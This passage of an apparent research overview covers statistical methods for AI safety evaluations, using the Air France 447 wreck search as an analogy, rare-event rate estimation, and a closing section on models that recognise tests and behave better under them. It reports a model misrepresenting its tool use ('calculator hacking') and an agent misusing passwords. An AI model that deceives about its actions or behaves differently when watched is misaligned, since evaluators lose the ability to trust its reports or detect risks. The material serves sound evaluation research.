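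Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, describe the same limit in cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four, so k repetitions should reduce the error to 4^(−k). But a memory fault may have altered the program so that it accepts every number. If the probability of such a fault is f, the error is

4^(−k) × (1 − f) + f

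which can never fall below f. They estimate f at 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in an ordinary computer's memory for a month. That sounds negligible, but it overtakes the test's own error after about 21 repetitions. Cryptographers who want an error of 2^(−128) would run 64, and the last 43 would achieve almost nothing.

A second test helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the two extremes for safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases. Their analysis doesn't cover safety evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

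Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the simulated project is recognisable as a simulation in both of the experts' tests, and that when it is not, each test independently has a 12.5% chance of failing for some other reason. Each test alone still has a 30% chance of not working. But unlimited use of both would leave A with a weight of 0.23, about twice the 0.11 it would have if the failures were independent.

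The new test should therefore change the part of the earlier test that the evaluator doubts. If the agent may be recognising the simulation, searching records of its real work might reduce that doubt, but a thousand new prompts in the same simulation would not. If the doubt is about the grader, a person could read a sample of the transcripts. Adding AI graders may do little. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that agreement between agents can look like independent confirmation when they all rely on the same evidence. In its experiments with a shared feed, acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and under review by a judge that could see the original material.

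Results can also be suspiciously clean. Suppose a grader normally raises one false flag per 1,000 transcripts. The chance of no flags in 10,000 transcripts is about 0.005%, so getting none suggests that the grader has stopped working. Gunn and colleagues found a similar effect with witnesses at a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%.

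### The search for Air France flight 447

A shared failure of this kind prolonged the search for Air France flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. In July 2010, after a year of failed searches, the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) asked the consulting firm Metron to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how Metron made the map.

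The aircraft had sent its position every ten minutes. From its last messages, the BEA calculated that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. The Metron team combined three distributions within this circle:

- The first, with a weight of 35%, treated every point in the circle as equally likely.
- The second, also with 35%, was a bell-shaped distribution centred on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles. It drew on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising height. All nine aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.
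- The third, with 30%, came from simulating the drift of recovered bodies backwards in time. The team gave it less weight because the ocean currents were so uncertain.

The team drew 75,000 possible locations from this mixture and gave them equal weights. For each failed search, they estimated the chance that the search would have missed a wreck at each location, and updated the weights by the rule above.

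The first search to fail was on the surface, where aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. The team used US Coast Guard tables to calculate the chance of a miss for each location, but thought such a long failure was unlikely if their assumptions were right. They therefore gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. So even a location where the tables implied certain detection lost only 30% of its weight before rescaling.

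Next, two ships towed underwater microphones for 31 days, listening for the beacons attached to the two flight recorders. The team estimated a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and a 0.8 chance that any one beacon had survived the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The team could not tell which case was closer to the truth, so they weighted the first at 25% and the second at 75%, which gave a detection probability of 0.77. The second beacon therefore raised the probability from 0.72 to only 0.77, compared with 0.92 if the beacons had been independent.

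The third and fourth searches used sonar to look for the wreckage itself. In August 2009, searchers covered an area south of the last known position. In April and May 2010, they began with a rectangle to the north-west, which oceanographers had calculated from drift and described as a 95% confidence zone. They then extended the search to the south and west. The team assumed a detection probability of 0.9 wherever the sonar had searched. They had some evidence for this, because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

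An earlier paper by the same team, *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2011), gives the probability that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by the end of each stage. It was 41% after the beacon search, 45% after the first sonar search and 58% after the second. If neither beacon had worked, the final probability was 29%, so half of the apparent progress depended on the chance that a beacon had worked.

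*In Search of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, 2011) reports that the team doubted the beacons before anyone found the wreck, although data from past crashes showed them to be highly reliable. The team therefore drew a second map, which assumed that both beacons had failed and ignored the beacon search. This restored the probability assigned to the area around the last known position, where ships had listened most thoroughly for the beacons.

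The next search began near the centre of the circle in late March 2011 and found the wreck after one week. According to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the wreck lay about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The site was inside the area the beacon search had covered and in a high-probability part of the dead-beacon map. The BEA estimates that the successful search cost €4 million. The failed sonar search of 2010 had cost €12 million.

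Nobody has fully established why the beacon search failed. The BEA calculates that a microphone passed about 2,350 metres from one beacon on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres the next day, which in theory was close enough for an operator to hear it. Stone and colleagues report that this beacon gave no signal when the BEA later connected it to a charged battery, and they conclude that the crash had damaged it. The BEA describes the beacon's signal as abnormal but is more cautious about the cause, because an examination two years later could not show whether the beacon had worked just after the crash. Searchers never found the other beacon.

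### Second thoughts about the map

Stone and colleagues write that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together instead of drawing two maps. Their figures imply a 16% chance before the search that neither beacon had survived. After the beacon search failed, that chance should have risen to about 27% overall, and to about 70% if the wreck was in the area covered. The BEA would then have had one map and an estimate of how far to trust the beacon search.

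A joint calculation also avoids counting the same evidence twice. The paper describes multiplying a location's chance of a miss by 0.23 for a search path within range. Treating two passes as independent would reduce that chance to about 5%. But a dead beacon is silent on both passes, so the team's assumptions about beacon survival imply about 17%. The difference mattered because the ships passed the wreck twice.

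The authors also regret how they used the drift analysis. They treated it as one of three alternative accounts of the crash, but now think they should have multiplied the combined weights from the other two by the likelihood of the drift evidence. Multiplying favours locations that fit all the evidence, whereas a weighted average of the three accounts also keeps weight on locations that fit only one.

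In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Welsh (2014) agrees that Bayesian analysis suited the problem but credits its users more than the method. The analysis reflects only the uncertainties that its users include, and Welsh asks whether the team had allowed for uncertainty in the weights of the three accounts. Welsh also points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed that the area covered by the beacon search did not contain it.

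Welsh also asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the drift data would have chosen a different search area in 2010. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014), Stone answers that the team's own drift analysis attempted this. It spread the possible crash sites over a very large area, and the oceanographers' rectangle fell in a very unlikely part of that area. In retrospect, Stone thinks the drift distribution would have been a fairly good starting map, though the team had little confidence in it at the time. The oceanographers had discarded paths they considered outliers, which may have made their rectangle look more certain than it was.

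Stone and colleagues claim that not using a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. But they are judging their own method by one success, and the last known position was an obvious place to look. The BEA's 2011 plan was simply to search outwards from the centre, leaving out areas that sonar had already covered. But it kept the area covered by the beacon search, and the doubts that Metron had made explicit supported that decision.

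### Keeping records that allow a revision

Metron could revise the map because the searchers had recorded where they looked and what equipment they used. After the beacon search, the BEA gave each square of its search grid a reliability rating based on the equipment used there and the depth of the water. The towed microphones rated well everywhere. A nuclear submarine had also listened for the beacons, but its rating fell with depth. A single figure for the total area searched would have hidden these differences.

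Evaluators need a similar record for each region. It should give the number of tests, the effort spent, the version of the model, its safeguards and tools, the test environment and the grader. It should also list the assumptions that several tests share, with a probability that each is wrong. If the evaluators later learn that the agent could recognise one simulated company, they can then lower the detection rate for every test that used it. They could not make this correction if they had recorded only "400 hours, no findings".

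Evaluators should also keep full transcripts. Nobody recorded the raw sound from the towed microphones, so the BEA could not check it afterwards for a faint signal in the noise. The BEA now considers such recordings essential.

In May 2010, the French Navy reported that signals in the submarine's recordings resembled those of a beacon. The BEA diverted a ship, which spent six days exploring about 300 square kilometres around the reported positions and found nothing. The wreck was 40 nautical miles away. Nobody had tested the submarine's equipment on beacon signals before the search, and the BEA advises against using unproven equipment. An evaluator who skips positive and negative controls runs the same risk, because an untested grader can produce false leads as well as false reassurance.

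### How old results lose their value

A null result applies to the model, safeguards and tools that the evaluator tested. An old search of the seabed for a sunken aircraft remains informative because the aircraft stays where it is, but a developer can change a model overnight, and the new version may behave differently.

A simple way to discount old results is to count only part of the effort behind them. Suppose the developer updates the agent after the 400 hours, and the experts decide that each old hour counts as half an hour of testing on the new version. The weights become 0.29 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.17 for D. The weights for A, C and D are between their original values and those in the table, while B's is slightly above both. The discount can differ by region. If the update changes only how the agent handles databases, the experts might keep most of the credit for A and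 C and drop the credit for B.

Even ignoring the old results completely only returns the weights to their starting values. If the developer gives the agent a new tool, the behaviour may be more likely than it was before any testing, or may occur in situations that no existing region covers. The experts then have to set new prior weights. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) says that, for engineered systems, updating directly from an old system's data makes the new system look better understood than it is, and that uncertainty about the effect of the change often outweighs the information in the old data.

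*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence might be worth in a favourable case. A self-driving car has driven without failure in winter, and an assessor wants to show that its failure rate in summer is at most one per 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident in advance that the rate in each season is below one per 10,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit these figures.

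After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises this to 89.9%, so they are worth only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would add little, partly because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. This ratio depends on the chosen figures, so evaluators should not apply it to language models. The example also doesn't cover the harder case of an updated model, since the car stays the same and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

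When a developer fixes a failure that testers found, it can be more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again with a clean record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright from 1997 that shows this.

For example, suppose an evaluator wants 99% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one test in 1,000, and initially considers every failure rate equally likely. This takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. If the model fails on the 1,000th test and the developer repairs it, the evaluator could discard the earlier results and start again, which would take another 4,600 tests without a failure. Counting the earlier results, including the failure, would instead take about 5,600 more. If the failure comes after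 about 2,000 tests, counting the earlier results takes fewer tests than starting again, because the earlier successes outweigh the failure. A cautious evaluator can calculate both figures and run the larger number of tests.

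## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur in use

When a search finds a dangerous behaviour, developers also need to know how often it will occur once people use the model. The search results don't give this rate. Suppose the evaluator of the office agent carries out the plan for 500 units of effort, about 313 tests in all, and catches the agent using unauthorised access three times, always in coding tasks with passwords within reach. That is about 1% of the tests. But the evaluator ran many of these tasks because they looked dangerous, so they made up 46% of the tests, while they might make up only 2% of the agent's real work. Another plan would have produced a different percentage for the same agent.

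A random sample of real tasks would give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it would contain few failures, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures. The standard error is about 10% of the estimated rate with 100 failures and about 50% with four. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that if a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, collecting 100 failures takes about 10 million responses.

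Some researchers respond to this trade-off by sampling real use on a very large scale and accepting that they will miss the rarest behaviours. Others measure risks too small to show up as failures and extrapolate from them, or aim their tests at failures and then correct the result mathematically.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct method is to test the new model on real conversations before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next reply, and automated graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and lies about using tools. The share of replies flagged for each kind was the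 forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at its real rates, the researchers finalised the forecasts that they analysed. For the earlier models, they compared the forecasts with the real rates retrospectively.

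They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts.

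Tests that use challenging prompts, chosen to elicit failures, can mislead about how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of these prompts that led the model to help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such help in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

The simulation's forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others under every model, so a forecast that nothing would change might also correlate well.

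Williams and colleagues also tested that simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate stays as it was under the previous model. They had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat it, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. An evaluator can't know beforehand which categories will change. The simulation has a clearer advantage in that it can forecast behaviours that no earlier model has shown.

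### Calculator hacking

One such behaviour was "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before the model's release.

The same behaviour later produced their largest error. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to 1.7 under GPT-5.4. It actually rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

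Chance cannot explain this error, because the forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, and a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases among them. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. For the worst forecasts, this difference explained most of the error. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since dealt with the problem.

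A confidence interval would not have revealed the error, because it reflects only the number of conversations. Ten times as many conversations in the same environment would have narrowed the interval around a wrong estimate.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and outside systems that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work, a language model simulated the tools' replies. The researchers gave this model the original record, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. An automated judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its rates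 of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records.

Only developers have access to recent user conversations with their models, but outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. These results cover only chat and only OpenAI's models.

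The rate in use also changes over time. In a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in service than they changed from that model to the next. Updates to the models' system prompts may explain some of this variation. A forecast therefore needs to state the period it covers as well as the population of users.

Replaying conversations cannot measure the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90% chance of containing no example.

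### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues avoid the need to see a failure by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which carries information even when every sampled answer is harmless. Their "Gumbel-tail" method uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among many more queries:

1. Draw m queries from the population of interest, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
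2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction S of the queries that score at least as high, which is about 1/1,000 for the top query and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

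The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its location and spread. When x is large, this is almost equal to exp(−(x − μ)/β), so log S falls in a straight line as x rises. Theory does not guarantee that the scores of language model queries belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the way models improve during training, and then checked whether it worked.

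A line through two points gives a simplified example of the method. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^(−6) and the highest is 10^(−4). Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, a tenfold step, reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, each further tenfold step reduces it by a third of its remaining value. The forecast for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries is then 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460. For 100,000 queries it is 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60. A developer who saw no failures in the original test would learn that, at that scale, some user will probably find a prompt that works about once in 60 attempts.

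The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest probability had been 10^(−4.5) instead of 10^(−4), the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about one in 340. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. They compared this with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

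The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the danger, while the log-normal method tends to underestimate it and so give false reassurance.

The highest elicitation probability is not itself a rate of failure. But the same line also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. For this share, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong by an average factor of six or seven, while the log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. The line can also supply elicitation probabilities for queries more dangerous than any in the test. With these, an evaluator can calculate the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once,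 draws the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n)

Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this in a single pass, but the result leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. Evaluators without token probabilities need this kind of repeated sampling. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

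The method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the tested ones. That is a reasonable starting point for ordinary users whose habits change slowly, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Tests of the method also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

Angell and colleagues ran a related test on 25 reworded versions of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in total. Estimates from 30% of the versions predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. But the researchers split the versions at random, so nearly every query in the 70% was a rewording of one that the forecast had already used. Predicting the effect of a new kind of request would be harder.

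### Correcting for a deliberate bias

Importance sampling keeps the search for failures and removes its bias afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the tests. If f(x) is 1 when the test shows a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from N tests is

(1/N) Σ f(x_i) P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Each failure has a weight of P/Q. Coding tasks with passwords have a probability of 0.02 in the office agent's real use and had a probability of 0.46 in its tests, so each failure counts as about 0.043 of a failure. Three failures in 313 tests give a rate of about 41 per 100,000 tasks, instead of the unweighted 1%. This assumes that the tests resemble the real coding tasks in which a password is within reach. If the evaluator designed the tests to be unusually tempting, the corrected figure is still too high.

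The formula also requires Q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. The evaluator ran no tests on ordinary short tasks in English, which fit none of the four listed regions and might make up 70% of the agent's work. If the agent misused its access in one of every 1,000 such tasks, that would add 70 failures per 100,000 tasks overall, more than the whole estimate. The evaluator could not tell from the results that the estimate left these failures out.

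One remedy is "defensive sampling", or drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use. If that share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10. Defensive sampling makes the omission visible but can make the estimate unstable, because a single failure with a weight of 10 would add about 3 percentage points to an estimate of 0.04%. An evaluator should therefore report how much one more failure in each region would change the result.

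In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton applied importance sampling to language models in a deliberately simple setting. The model always picks the most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often random inputs from a stated distribution make it pick one particular token. Their method looks for inputs that produce the token and weights them by their original probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, on tokens with true probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the method often finds no input that produces them, so its estimate is exactly zero.

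Wu and Hilton also proposed a method that cannot get stuck in this way. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token. But the calculation assumes the two parts are independent, and when they aren't, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

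Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on inputs without looking inside the model. They wrote mathematics problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and found that failures clustered on particular values. When gpt-oss-20b answered one template about juggling balls, 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers started with random versions, recorded which values appeared in the failures, and sampled those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, they estimated the failure rate with the formula above.

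In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model answers than random testing to reach the same precision. On every other template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and on some there was almost none. The method worked best when the model answered each problem many times and the majority answer counted, because voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors. It helped little where failures were spread evenly.

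The procedure also gets no information from a round without failures, so it can't start if failures are too rare to appear in the first samples. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures. They also report savings only for settings where the confidence intervals had proved reliable against a very large reference sample, which an evaluator facing an unknown rate doesn't have. Safety tests would need a similar list of features, such as the available tools and the length of the task, with known frequencies in real use. Developers rarely publish this information.

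### Biasing the responses

The same correction works for a single prompt whose harmful responses are rare. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model with "activation steering", which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

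Steering harder produces more harmful responses, but they may be responses the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the estimate erratic. The researchers therefore mix the two models' predictions, or return to the original model after the first few tokens, and use a trial run to choose the best combination. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling to get matching results.

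The evidence for this is limited to moderately rare behaviour, because the reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request and the comparison excluded requests that drew no harmful response in those samples. Some of the published estimates are far too small to check with that many samples. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about five in a trillion for one harmful request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a reworded version. The higher estimate is plausible and easy to check, but the lower one may only mean that the unsafe version of the model rarely produced the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give. The method also needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators of leading commercial models do not have.

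Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, bias the responses without building a second model. They cut a complete response at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring responses with a more extreme score. They repeat this process with several strengths of bias and combine the results to get the weights needed to recover the original probabilities. They demonstrated the method on a very small model trained on children's stories, where the rare event was a story that is hard to read. A formula can measure readability with almost no computation, but grading millions of responses for signs of deception would take far more.

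Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. They write many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their apparent chance of ending in the rare event. Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and only two look promising. The method might make 50 copies from the promising pair and keep 50 of the other 98. To preserve each group's total weight, each promising copy gets a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the others gets 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the promising copies end in harmful responses and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

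Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. They group responses by the model's internal activity, which again requires access to its internals. The same samples can be reused with a new definition of harm, whereas a model built to be unsafe may not produce the kind of response that definition covers.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading when only a few runs are possible. If one run in 50 reaches a harmful response, 49 runs will give an estimate of zero and the other will give about 50 times the true rate. An evaluator who can do only one run will therefore nearly always get an estimate of zero.

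### Climbing through levels

Subset simulation divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies it in a system called RareTrap, which estimates how often random prompts cause extremely long or endlessly repetitive responses.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to these prompts and accepted a change only if the response still reached 878 tokens. This produced a new set of 1,000, of which the top tenth reached 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the level to 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is the product of the steps:

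0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 evaluations, 1,000 for the first set and 900 for each of the other three. Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found about one such response, too few for a useful estimate. However, many of the 1,000 prompts in the final set descend from the same few ancestors, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent draws.

The paper reports that as few as 200 evaluations were needed, but only when at least 10% of random prompts triggered the behaviour, so that plain sampling was enough. That happened in 16 of the 40 cases with openly available models. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. In four cases where the researchers could also use plain sampling, the two methods agreed. The paper does not claim that its estimates are accurate for much lower probabilities.

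RareTrap's figures are rates on randomly generated prompts, not rates in real use, as the paper states. To produce a prompt, the system draws 200 random numbers and uses them to pick 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. This gives every tested model the same well-defined population of prompts, but nobody has shown that it resembles what users type. The choice of surrogate can change the result by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts drawn from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of prompts drawn from Qwen3-0.6B's. An evaluator can use such figures to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how many users will see the behaviour.

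RareTrap needs no access to the model's internals, only prompts, responses and a score that rises gradually towards the target. Response length works as such a score, but many dangerous behaviours don't provide one, because an agent either uses a stolen password or doesn't. An evaluator could award points for intermediate steps, such as searching for password files. But if the agent usually misuses passwords that it finds by chance, selecting for searches would steer the simulation away from the way misuse usually happens.

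Parulekar and Liu's method climbs through levels in a similar way, but it varies the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. On models with one and four layers, it was generally more accurate than Wu and Hilton's older recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator should therefore decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method.

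### How each method can go wrong unnoticed

An estimate can be badly wrong even when the calculation runs without problems and the confidence interval is narrow. For each method, the table lists the access it needs and the hidden errors most likely to affect it.

| Method | Access needed | Likely hidden error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | Recent real conversations, or a public substitute | Simulated tools or software behave differently from the real ones | Too high or too low |
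| Gumbel-tail forecast | Token probabilities, or many responses per query | Users or attackers turn to a kind of query missing from the test | Usually too low |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Known frequencies of inputs in real use | Failures occur where few or no tests went | Usually too low |
| Importance sampling with an unsafe model | Model weights | The unsafe version fails in different ways from the original | Usually too low |
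| Weighted ensemble | Internal activity, and the ability to continue unfinished responses | No run reaches the rare event | Usually zero, occasionally far too high |
| Subset simulation | Prompts and responses, with a gradual score | The score leads away from the real failure, or the prompts are unlike real ones | Too low in the first case, either way in the second |

Grader mistakes affect every row. The grader described earlier, which raised about 1,000 false flags alongside 9 true ones, would inflate the estimated rate a hundredfold unless a person checked the flags. Importance sampling can make this worse, because a false flag on an ordinary response may carry a much larger weight than a true failure. The check on real traffic by Williams and colleagues does not remove this problem, because they used the same graders before and after release. Agreement between the two results shows that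 the simulation predicted what the graders would flag, which may differ from what the model did.

Evaluators can test an estimation method on a behaviour common enough for plain sampling to measure, as most of the studies above did. This can expose faulty weights or software, but it gives less assurance about behaviours a thousand times rarer, which may have different causes. Comparing the results of two methods that depend on different assumptions is a stronger check. If replayed conversations give an estimate of 40 failures per 100,000 tasks and reweighted red-teaming gives two, at least one estimate is wrong, and the evaluator should find out why before using either.

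## When the model behaves differently under test

Most of the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the evaluator may find no dangerous behaviour in a model that will misbehave for its users.

### How recognition changes the detection function

In the office agent example, each short coding test has a 2% chance of revealing unauthorised access, so the plan's 145 coding tests have about a 95% chance of finding it if it is there. Now suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. How much this lowers the chance of detection depends on whether recognition varies from test to test.

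If the agent recognises each test independently of the others, perhaps from accidental details, the chance that a test reveals the dangerous behaviour falls to 0.2%. The 145 tests then have a 25% chance of revealing it at least once, and running ten times as many would restore the original 95%.

But the tests may all take place in the same simulated office, with a 90% chance that the agent recognises it. In that case, either all the tests can work or none can. The 145 tests then have a 9.5% chance of success, and ten times as many have a 10% chance. As before, the chance of detection can't exceed the chance that the tests can work at all, which here is 10%. If the behaviour could occur only in coding tasks, even an endless run of clean tests would lower a 20% suspicion only to 18.4%.

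### A limit that many tests share

Kaur sketches a similar argument for any combination of tests. Suppose a model adopts one policy whenever it infers that it is under test. Automated chats, expert red-teaming and agent tasks then all observe the same policy, and the model's true safety affects their results only through it. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what the results can reveal:

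I(S; R_1, ..., R_n) ≤ I(S; Z)

Here S is whether the model is dangerous, Z is its test-time policy, and R_1 to R_n are the test results. I is mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

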